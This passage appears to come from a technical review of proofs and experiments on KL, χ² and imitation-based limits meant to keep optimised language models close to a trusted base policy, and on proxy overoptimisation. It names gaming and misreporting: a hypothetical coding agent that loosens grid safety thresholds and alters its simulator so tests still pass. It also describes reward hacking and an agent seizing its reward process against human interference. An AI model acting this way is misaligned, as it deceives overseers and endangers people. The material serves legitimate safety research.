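In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) applies the square-root bound to language models and points out that no training algorithm can beat it. A larger gain is possible only if rewards under the base policy have heavier tails. For sub-gamma rewards, whose tails can be as heavy as an exponential distribution's, the bound is σ√(2D) + cD, where c measures how slowly the tail shrinks. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, the expected reward can rise by at most 4 if the base policy's rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If they are exponentially distributed with the same standard deviation, it can rise by 10.4, and the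 bound is 12.

The bound becomes tighter if we also know the tails of the reward under the optimised policy. Mroueh uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

D_α(π‖π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ π(a)^α · π₀(a)^(1−α).

It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and it is never larger for α below 1. If the reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the base policy and σ_π under the optimised one, then for every α between 0 and 1,

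gain ≤ √( 2 · [(1 − α)σ_π² + ασ²] · D_α(π‖π₀)/α ).

As α approaches 0, this becomes a bound in terms of KL(base‖optimised) and σ_π. Suppose training raises the graders' average mark by 10 points and halves the standard deviation to 5. KL(optimised‖base) is then 0.82 nats, for which the square-root bound allows a gain of 12.8 points, while the bound near α = 0 allows 11.8. The second bound is slightly tighter, but developers can calculate it only after they know how the optimised policy's rewards are distributed.

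These results concern the reward that training optimises, which may be only a proxy for the true reward. Mroueh proves that the gain in true reward is at most the gain in proxy reward minus a term for how much the proxy overestimates. He assumes that this overestimate grows at least in proportion to the divergence, at δ points per nat. If the policies that are best for the proxy and for the true reward have about the same divergence D, the true gain is at most σ√(2D) − δD. With σ = 10 and δ = 5, this limit rises to 10 points at 2 nats and falls back to zero at 8. The proof shows that true reward must eventually fall if overestimation grows in this way, but it doesn't show that overestimation does grow in this way.

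For best-of-n, Mroueh instead assumes that the proxy is within ε of the true reward for every possible output. The gains in proxy and true reward then differ by at most 2ε times the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any outcome. With ten drafts this distance is at most 0.70, so a proxy accurate to within 3 points can misstate the gain by at most 4.2 points. However, a proxy is seldom this accurate on outputs unlike any its designers have seen.

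### When extreme rewards are too common

A reward is heavy-tailed if P(r > t) falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases, meaning that exp(st) · P(r > t) grows without limit for every positive s. The average of exp(r/β) is then infinite for every positive β, so the exponential reweighting does not exist and no policy is best.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL budget does not limit average reward if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average under the base policy. For any target M and any positive budget D, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below D.

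To construct such a policy, we choose a high threshold t and scale up the probability of all rewards above t until their total probability is c/t. Each of these rewards exceeds t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(r > t)). For an exponential tail, where P(r > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm is t, so the divergence stays near c however high t is. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

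For example, the Pareto distribution with P(r > t) = t⁻² for t ≥ 1 has an average of 2. Rewards above a million have a base probability of one in a trillion, and an optimised policy can raise this to 0.1% with a divergence of about 0.02 nats. This adds at least 1,000 to the average reward, because 0.1% of a million is 1,000. If the policy scales up the whole tail evenly, it adds about 2,000, because rewards above a million average two million. With the same divergence, the average of a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1 could rise by at most 0.2.

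| Threshold t | Base probability above t | Optimised probability above t | Divergence (nats) | Added to the average, at least about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10% | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1,000 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0000001% | 0.00000003 | 1,000 |

An exponential reward with an average of 1 would need about 993 nats to gain 1,000.

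The theorem follows from the KL ceiling on the probability of a single outcome. For a fixed KL budget, that ceiling shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(1/q) as the outcome's probability q under the base policy falls. If the reward for ever rarer outcomes grows faster than ln(1/q), they can contribute an unlimited amount to the average reward.

### What happens to the true value

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true value V plus an error X. They prove that a light-tailed quantity has a bounded average when the KL divergence is capped, and that this average returns to the base policy's level as the divergence approaches zero. If V is light-tailed but the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, the policies in the construction can therefore get unlimited proxy reward while their true value is no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart",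 after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. None of these results requires X and V to be independent.

The catastrophe in this theorem is that optimisation achieves nothing of value. Optimisation can also do actual harm if the possible losses in true value are heavy-tailed. The theorem then applies to those losses too, so a policy with a tiny divergence can have an average loss of any size. Losses from pandemics and wars are plausibly heavy-tailed, because the worst events account for much of the total damage.

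The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed KL penalty would more likely make both the reward and the divergence grow without bound, which could still increase true value. They are more pessimistic about a fixed limit on the divergence. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its replies, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how large an error it exploits. Once the average reward is enormous, optimisation lowers quality first, because this reduces the divergence and barely reduces the reward, whereas exploiting the error less often would reduce the reward a lot.

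Capping the reward prevents this failure, because a bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed, but the cap can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where returns are heavy-tailed. If the agent's reward stops falling at some maximum loss, the agent has no reason to prefer a loss of that size to bankruptcy.

Heavy-tailed error also undermines methods that do not use KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that keeps only actions scoring above a threshold, as a quantiliser does. They assume that the error and the true value are independent, that the error meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and that the true value has a much lighter tail. Under these assumptions, the average true value of the selected actions falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises.

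Suppose the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has the Pareto distribution above. A quantiliser that keeps the top 1% of the base policy's actions raises the average true value by about 0.2. Keeping only the top 0.01% raises it by about 0.02, because those actions score above roughly 100, and nearly all of them do so because of error. If the error is instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, the gains are 1.9 and 2.8. The quantiliser's cap on harm holds for both error distributions, but when the error is heavy-tailed, the quantiliser offers little benefit to justify the risk.

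### Light tails and the role of independence

Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value has no maximum, its average under the best policy rises without limit as developers reduce the KL penalty towards zero.

This happens because the exponential reweighting multiplies base probabilities by exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the policy selects for true value as strongly as if the proxy contained no error. This argument requires the average of exp(X/β) to be finite for every β, as it is for a normal error. An exponential error is a borderline case, since the average becomes infinite once β is small enough.

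Independent errors still reduce the gain in V from a given KL budget. If V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that optimises V directly can raise the mean of V by 2 with a budget of 2 nats. Optimising the proxy raises it by only about 1.4, because part of the budget goes to selecting actions with favourable errors.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They also show that it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true value, using a counterexample in which actions are selected by threshold. The true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is accurate for very good and very bad actions, but for those within one standard deviation of the average it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores come almost entirely from actions near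 the average with large positive errors, because an error of 6 is far more common than a true value of 6. As selection gets stricter, the average true value eventually returns to the base policy's, even though every distribution involved is light-tailed.

A language model's replies may well follow this pattern. People usually agree on which replies are excellent and which are dreadful, and the reward model may be least accurate for the replies in between.

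### A guarantee from correlation and χ²

The χ² divergence supports a guarantee that doesn't require light tails or independence. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want under ordinary behaviour. For example, if a few self-driving cars are meant to ease congestion, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because commutes in normal traffic get shorter as average speed rises. Optimising average speed in a simulator led the cars to block the motorway's slip roads, which let traffic on the motorway move freely but left the drivers waiting to join it at a standstill.

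Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as any reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Unlike the assumption that the proxy is within ε of the true reward everywhere, this definition of a proxy allows it to be very wrong about things the base policy hardly ever does.

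Write ρ for the correlation, and measure each reward's gain in its own standard deviations under the base policy. The theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²) ).

The proof uses the covariance argument behind the χ² ceiling on a single outcome, which shows that changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proof applies this bound to the standardised proxy minus ρ times the standardised true reward, which is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. This difference has variance 1 − ρ² under the base policy, so the proxy's gain can exceed ρ times the true gain by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

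With a correlation of 0.8, the square root is 0.6√χ². For a quantiliser acting on a normally distributed proxy, keeping the top half gives χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.80 standard deviations, which guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. Keeping the top tenth gives χ² = 9 and a proxy gain of 1.75, but the guaranteed gain falls to −0.06. If the true reward is also normal and linearly related to the proxy, the actual gains are 0.64 and 1.40. The guarantee is much lower because it must hold for every relationship between proxy and true reward that gives a correlation of 0.8.

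The next example shows why χ² succeeds where KL fails. Suppose a proxy equals a true reward with a standard deviation of 1, except on one worthless action, which has a base probability of one in a trillion and whose reward the proxy overstates by 100,000. This error is so rare that the correlation is still 0.995. A policy with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats can take the action 0.1% of the time, which raises the proxy by 100 but doesn't raise the true reward. The χ² divergence of that policy is about a million. In the theorem, the proxy gain is then 99.5 standard deviations and the deduction is also 99.5, which correctly leaves no improvement.

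A policy that maximises the lower bound can never do worse than the base policy, because the base policy itself has a bound of zero. But for any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero. Developers also have to estimate the correlation ρ by measuring the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. An error as rare as one in a trillion would not appear in that sample, so in the example they would estimate a correlation of 1 and deduct nothing.

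The theorem also requires the rewards to have finite variance, which is a weaker condition than light tails. The Pareto reward with P(r > t) = t⁻² just fails this condition, and even a fixed limit on the χ² divergence does not bound its average under the optimised policy.

In tasks with many steps, the χ² divergence in the theorem compares the share of time each policy spends taking each action in each situation, whereas Kosoy's quantilal control compares only the time spent in each situation. Limiting the average divergence between action choices is not enough. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for a very broad class of such penalties, including KL and χ², there is a problem in which a policy beats the base policy on the penalised objective but earns less true reward. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly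 less insulin than the base policy at each step, and over time the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. When a language model writes a single reply, the whole reply counts as one action, so both ways of measuring divergence give the same result.

### Learning from preferences with a χ² penalty

A proxy can also go wrong because its designers had too little data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study training from a fixed set of human comparisons between pairs of the base policy's replies. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on these comparisons without a separate reward model and includes an implicit KL penalty. Huang and colleagues replace the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in DPO with the ratio plus its logarithm. This one-line change adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty.

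The best policy under the combined penalty behaves rather like a quantiliser, because it limits how much more likely any action can become than under the base policy. If rewards span a range R and the penalty has weight β, no action's likelihood ratio can exceed 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty alone, the ratio can approach exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. An action with a base probability of one in a million can therefore reach 11 in a million under the combined penalty, and about 2% under KL alone.

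Huang and colleagues prove that, given n comparisons, the average reward of a policy trained with their method falls short of any rival policy's by at most an amount of order √(C/n). Here C is the rival's average likelihood ratio, which equals 1 plus its χ² divergence from the base policy. (Their definition of χ² includes a factor of one half, which is omitted here.) A quantiliser has C = 1/f, so matching one with f = 0.01 takes about ten times as many comparisons as matching one with f = 0.1. The guarantee for DPO depends instead on the policy that the data cover worst, even if nobody wants to use that policy. In an example they construct, the error of their method shrinks like 1/√n, while the error of DPO shrinks like 1/ln n at best. Halving the error reached with a thousand comparisons would take four thousand with their method and, even at its best rate, a million with DPO.

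The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the family of policies includes the best one under the combined penalty. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The most important assumption for safety is that people's comparisons reflect the true reward, apart from random variation. If every labeller makes the same mistake, more data cannot correct it, and the guarantee applies to what the labellers prefer rather than the true reward.

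### A χ² limit needs a capable base policy

Thomas Kwa thinks the correlation theorem shows that χ² works where KL does not, but he expects χ² to be useful mainly when the base policy is already capable. A modest χ² budget, like a quantiliser's cap, also limits the probability of rare outcomes that the designers want.

If the base policy completes a task 10% of the time, raising that to 50% requires a χ² divergence of about 1.8. The same budget limits an accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy to a probability of about 0.13%. If the base policy completes the task only once in a million attempts, reaching 50% requires a χ² of about 250,000. That budget would also allow an equally rare accident to reach 50%, so it protects no better than the KL budget did in the example of the equally rare cure and catastrophe.

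## Proofs about imitated base policies and misspecified goals

Capable base policies usually come from imitation. A language model, for example, learns to predict text that people wrote. Developers trust the model because they trust those people, but the model may be far more likely than the people to reach the target outcome. The upper bound on p, the optimised policy's probability of reaching that outcome, depends on the model's probability, q, rather than the people's.

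### The people and the model that imitates them

The trusted policy is the behaviour of the people whom the model imitates. Cohen and colleagues require these people to be trusted only to avoid the particular outcomes that the designers fear. The base policy is a model of the trusted policy, learned from a finite record of what the people did.

Imitation training raises the probability the model assigns to the people's recorded actions, which keeps KL(trusted‖base) small. A KL budget keeps KL(optimised‖base) small. Together they still do not limit KL(optimised‖trusted), the divergence that matters for safety, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality as ordinary distances do.

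Cohen and colleagues use a single yes-or-no action to prove that KL(optimised‖trusted) can be infinite even when the optimised and trusted policies are both close to the base policy. Suppose the people whose behaviour defines the trusted policy never take the action, while the base policy and the optimised policy both take it 0.5% of the time. KL(optimised‖base) is then zero, and KL(trusted‖base) is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats. KL(optimised‖trusted) is infinite because the optimised policy sometimes does what the people never do. The same example works for any limit ε on the other two divergences, however small, if the action's probability is ε/2.

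KL(optimised‖trusted) is infinite only because the people never take the action. If they took it once in a trillion occasions, the divergence would be only about 0.11 nats. In either case, the base policy takes the action far more often than the people do, even before any optimisation.

The gap between a model and the people it imitates grows with the length of the output. Suppose that at each token a model has a 0.1% chance of a slip that people never make. Its imitation error is 0.001 nats per token, but 86% of its 2,000-token answers contain at least one slip. A policy with zero KL divergence from this model makes these slips just as often.

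### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator that is as good as theory allows, so better imitation would not remove the problem. The imitator starts with many models of the people it imitates and gives each one a prior weight. It raises the weight of models that predicted the people's actions well and lowers the weight of the others. Its own prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

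Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, uses all possible computer programs as its models. A program n bits long has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence.

Suppose the online shop has sold only clothes, and its program has learned from years of clerks' replies to complaints about clothes. The shop starts selling kettles, and the first complaint about a kettle arrives. The records fit the theory that the clerks will carry on as before. They also fit, equally well, the theory that the clerks will give every customer a full refund once anyone has complained about a kettle. If the extra clause in the second theory takes 10 bits, a careful imitator gives that theory a weight of about 1/1,024, even if no clerk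 would behave that way.

If the optimised policy gives everyone a full refund from that moment on, its divergence from the imitator stops growing. Its divergence from the real clerks grows by ln 16, or 2.77 nats, with each further refund, because they offer a full refund one time in 16, independently each time.

| Full refunds in a row | KL from the clerks (nats) | KL from the imitator (nats) |
|---|---|---|
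| 1 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 5.32 |
| 3 | 8.32 | 6.71 |
| 10 | 27.7 | 6.93 |
| 1,000 | 2,773 | 6.93 |

The imitator predicts each reply from the replies so far, and it treats the optimised policy's refunds as if the clerks had given them. After three or four refunds, it assigns a probability close to 1 to the clerks now refunding everyone, so further refunds add almost nothing to the KL divergence. The total KL divergence cannot exceed ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats, because the imitator assigned a probability of at least 1/1,024 to the whole pattern of refunds from the start.

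### The general theorem

The theorem replaces "refund everyone" with "do whatever earns the most reward". Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let K stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. Then for any target below the best expected reward that the agent could achieve by its own predictions, some policy exceeds the target with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

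Δ = K(E) + K(reward function) + K(stopping number) + d bits

over the rest of the agent's life. This is 0.69Δ nats. (The published statement has a looser constant, but the proof gives this one.) The constant d covers the code for searching through plans, applying Bayes' rule and switching from one behaviour to another.

The proof pairs each program in the imitator's collection with a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy that beats the target and follows it. The variant is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so data from before then does not change the ratio of their weights. This holds for every program, so the variants together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every future sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ)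 times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The likelihood ratio is thus at most 2^Δ, and the average of its logarithm at most Δ bits, however long the sequence.

The stopping number determines when the search has found a good enough policy. Cohen and colleagues admit that its length is harder to interpret than the other terms. Anyone making the argument can choose a target that keeps the number short, perhaps by accepting slightly less reward.

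An agent can also copy the base policy until something simple and new happens. By the chain rule, copying uses none of its KL budget, so the agent still has the whole budget when the event occurs.

High reward is not necessarily harmful. Cohen and colleagues add a premise, which the theorem does not prove, that a capable agent could keep its reward at the maximum permanently only by unsafe means, such as seizing control of the process that sets the reward and stopping people from interfering. If that is true, designers would want the limit on divergence to prevent near-maximal reward, but the theorem shows that a budget of Δ bits or more won't.

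Actual budgets may or may not be that large, depending on Δ, for which Cohen and colleagues give no figure. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the divergence would be 693 nats, far above a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation. For an agent that runs for a million tokens without a fresh start, the same divergence would average only 0.0007 nats per token. The theorem is therefore most worrying for long-lived agents whose developers monitor only the per-token divergence.

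Capping the likelihood ratio reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the kettle example, the probability that the clerks themselves would refund everyone is practically zero, but the imitator's probability, q, is at least 1/1,024, and both limits are calculated from q. A quantiliser with f = 0.1 over the agent's whole life could refund everyone with a probability of up to about 1%, while a KL budget of 1 nat would allow about 22%.

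### How slowly more data helps

The amount of training data does not appear directly in the formula for Δ. More data can help, because once the simple events have occurred, the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur by time t grows more slowly than every computable function of t that tends to infinity, including log log t.

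The proof uses the event "T steps have now passed", which is always unprecedented when it happens. Describing this event takes about as many bits as describing T, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, after a million steps, the event "a billion steps have passed" has not yet happened, and describing it takes hardly any more code than describing "a million steps have passed".

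This event may not happen until long after the agent has stopped running, so the result is less informative about an agent that will run for a fixed time. But novelty can also come from sources other than clocks. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that were absent from enormous sets of driving data.

### Why not limit a different distance?

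Cohen and colleagues prove that replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any outcome, fails even when the base policy imitates the people perfectly. If a policy maximises expected reward within a limit on total variation, the only actions it takes more often than the base policy are those that maximise expected reward.

The best policy within the limit raises the probability of reward-maximising actions only. If a policy raised the probability of any other action, shifting some of that increase to a reward-maximising action would raise the expected reward without increasing the distance from the base policy, so the policy could not have been the best one. When the reward-maximising action is the dangerous one, all the probability that the limit allows the policy to move therefore goes to that action.

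The base probability of the dangerous action also makes no difference to how much a total variation limit lets a policy add to it. With a limit of 7 percentage points, a policy can take an action 7% of the time even if the people being imitated never take it, which a KL budget would rule out. Both this limit and a KL budget of 0.01 nats let a policy raise a 50% chance to about 57%, but for a one-in-a-million outcome the total variation limit still allows 7%, while the KL budget allows 0.16%.

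### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues keep the KL budget but replace the base policy with an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator underestimates the probability of every action and, when uncertain, queries a person about what to do.

This pessimistic imitator ranks its models by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These minimum probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the kept models differ, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

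Suppose that after the first kettle complaint the imitator keeps two theories: that the clerks carry on as before, and that they refund everyone. The first gives a full refund a probability of 1/16 and the second gives it 1, so the imitator uses the lower value, 1/16. The second theory gives every other reply a probability of zero, so the imitator does too. It asks a clerk with the remaining probability, 15/16. Once a clerk answers with an apology, the theory that everyone gets a refund is ruled out, and the imitator can go back to answering complaints itself.

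The guarantee follows from taking the minimum. If the true model of the people is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Every likelihood ratio measured against the imitator is then at least as large as the same ratio measured against the people, so

KL(optimised‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(optimised‖trusted).

A KL budget measured from the imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people it imitates, and it excludes anything those people would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

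The probability that the imitator never drops the true model is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator has about half a million models, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start with equal weight, the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most about five in a billion. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

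The proven limit on how often the agent asks is much weaker. The expected sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so requests must become rarer. But for the travel agent, the bound on that sum is about 10⁵⁰, which would allow a request at every step for longer than any agent will run. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda are unsure whether a better proof could improve this bound.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic task, because it would have to find every plausible model of the people it imitates among an astronomical number of programs. A group of separately trained neural networks could replace the kept models, and the imitator would use the lowest of their predictions. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks may all miss the same plausible theory. Designers would also have to choose α without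 knowing w, and the initial collection must include the true model.

Even a perfect version has drawbacks. The optimised policy must be allowed to stop and ask, or there may be no policy within the KL budget. It also cannot do anything that the people imitated by the base policy would never do, which rules out some of what people want from a superhuman system.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses an agent's inability to rule out simple surprises to make it safer. The agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a huge loss, L. After any simple unprecedented event, the agent cannot rule out that the loss will follow, so its expected reward drops below a threshold and a trusted mentor takes over. If L is large enough, the optimising part of the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor has.

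Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required L, and the proven limit on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to L. The agent also treats good surprises like bad ones. Like the pessimistic imitator, it is a mathematical ideal that nobody can run.

### The objection that neural networks are not ideal reasoners

Solomonoff induction cannot be computed exactly, and no language model works by weighing all possible programs. A network may give no weight to theories that an ideal reasoner would keep, or it may give odd behaviour some probability for unrelated reasons. Cohen and colleagues accept that the main limitation of their negative results is their reliance on this unrealistic algorithm.

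They answer that Solomonoff induction describes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If a KL budget fails with such an imitator, developers should not expect the budget to become safer as their systems become more careful and open-minded. They also cite OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. In a language-model experiment they report, optimisation did amplify simple behaviour.

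The answer makes the theorem relevant, but a developer cannot use an approximate preference for short programs to calculate how much probability a particular network gives to a particular simple behaviour after a new event. The yes-or-no example is better supported because it needs no assumption about how the base policy learned. Any model that gives some probability to what people never do has the same gap.

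### How much a safe objective must specify

Even with a perfect imitator as the base policy, the reward could still be misspecified. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's wishes a fixed objective must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. The objectives they study score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about.

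One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This increases both the proxy reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An untrained agent that issued random commands would do much less damage, because it would rarely get a change accepted.

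Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe against two baselines. An agent that chooses its policy without knowing anything about the world or people's wishes achieves a value of V₀, which is useless but harmless. An agent that knows the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary objective achieves an average of V̄, which they take to be close to zero and far below V₀. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V† between the two. Then an objective that keeps the average value at V† or above must share at least

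(1/a) · d(V† ‖ V̄ + s/2)

of information with the true reward. Here d is the same two-outcome divergence as in the KL ceiling, and s is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an arbitrary objective. The number a measures attainability. For each outcome, take the chance that an agent with full knowledge of its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face; a is the highest such chance for any outcome.

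Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + s/2 is 0.001 and a is one in a billion. The divergence is then about 4 bits, so the objective must contain at least 4 billion bits of information about what people want. A person's judgement of which of two outcomes is better provides at most one bit, so an objective learned only from such comparisons would need at least 4 billion of them.

The factor 1/a arises because designers write the objective before they know which outcomes will be possible. In a simplified case, a billion situations are equally likely, and each has its own separate set of attainable outcomes. The agent will choose whichever attainable outcome the proxy scores highest, so the proxy must rank a good outcome first in nearly every set. By the data processing inequality, this takes about 4 bits per set, and the bits add up because information about one set doesn't help with another.

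That last step relies on the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that from learning it is bad to flood one city, we could not infer anything about flooding the next. It also assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable. People's wishes are much more regular than independent rewards would be, and designers rely on this regularity whenever they train a reward model on examples.

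Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout a cell and independent rewards in different cells. The bound then uses the attainability of a whole cell. They argue that this can be as low as the attainability of one outcome, for instance if the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. This is unlikely to hold for broad categories of good outcome. If a cell contains a thousand outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is about one in a thousand, and the factor falls from a million to a thousand.

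Their estimate for the coding agent also calls for caution, because the divergence in the formula reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, which can take far less information than describing one completely. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that millions or billions of outcomes would be needed. But if one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough to pick out a safe one. The theorem supports a prohibitive requirement only if safe outcomes are extremely rare, seldom attainable and hard to generalise about.

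### Some optimisation of a poor proxy can still help

The lower bound applies to an agent that maximises its proxy without a KL penalty. For an agent with a KL penalty, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits a proxy may carry about the true reward, there is some proxy within that limit, and some penalty strength, for which the agent does better on average than V₀. The result requires only that policies that look equally good without information about the true reward sometimes differ in true value.

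The base policy is a random choice among those equally promising policies. The proof builds a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent, normally distributed noise to every outcome. If the KL penalty, β per nat, is very strong, the resulting exponential reweighting changes the average true value by about η/β times the variance of true value among the base policies. The noise averages out and a variance cannot be negative, so the first small step of optimisation raises the average true value.

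The gain in true value can be tiny. Suppose two policies have true values of 1 and 0, and the base policy picks each half the time. If η is 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty is 10 points of proxy reward per nat, the average true value rises from 0.5 to 0.50025, at an average divergence of about 0.0025 nats. With a perfect proxy, the same divergence would raise it to about 0.535, a gain about 140 times as large.

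The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist. The proxy is the true reward plus well-behaved noise, so designers would need the true reward to construct it. A real reward model can have systematic errors that optimisation exploits from the first step, and the theorem does not guarantee an improvement for such a proxy. The theorem also uses a random base policy, which is harmless because it knows nothing, whereas a language model already knows a great deal about the world.

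The proof shows that some sufficiently strong penalty works, but it doesn't establish how strong the penalty must be, how far developers could relax it before the gains disappeared, or how they would notice. To find the best penalty strength, developers would have to measure the true reward as they relaxed the penalty, but they use a proxy because the true reward is hard to measure.

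## Controlled experiments on KL limits and quantilisation

Experiments on KL limits and quantilisers have measured how much reward a policy earns, how its behaviour changes, and how quickly extreme rewards become rare. None measures the probability of a catastrophe. An outcome with a one-in-a-million base probability would rarely occur in experiments of this size, and researchers don't want to cause a real catastrophe to test a formula. The experiments can still test assumptions behind the proofs, such as whether true reward falls as the KL divergence grows.

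### A gold reward and its proxies

Telling whether training has improved a language model's answers takes many human judgements, and measuring how the answers' quality changes during training takes far more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

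The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two simple formulas fit the gold curves well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gain in gold score is

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies have a smaller β, so the fall comes later. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but they also tested the first one on new data. They settled on it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then gave good predictions up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

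The best-of-n formula has the same form as Mroueh's limit on true reward, which somewhat supports his assumption about how fast the proxy's overestimate grows. For reinforcement learning, the loss grows more slowly than the divergence.

Whatever the constants, the formulas fix how quickly the gain disappears after its peak. Best-of-n loses all of it by four times the peak's divergence, and reinforcement learning by about 7.4 times. The table shows both curves with the peak placed at 8 nats, alongside the KL ceiling for an outcome with a base probability of one in a million. (In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak.)

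| KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain | KL ceiling on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 60% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% | 18% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 32 | 0% | 61% | no limit |

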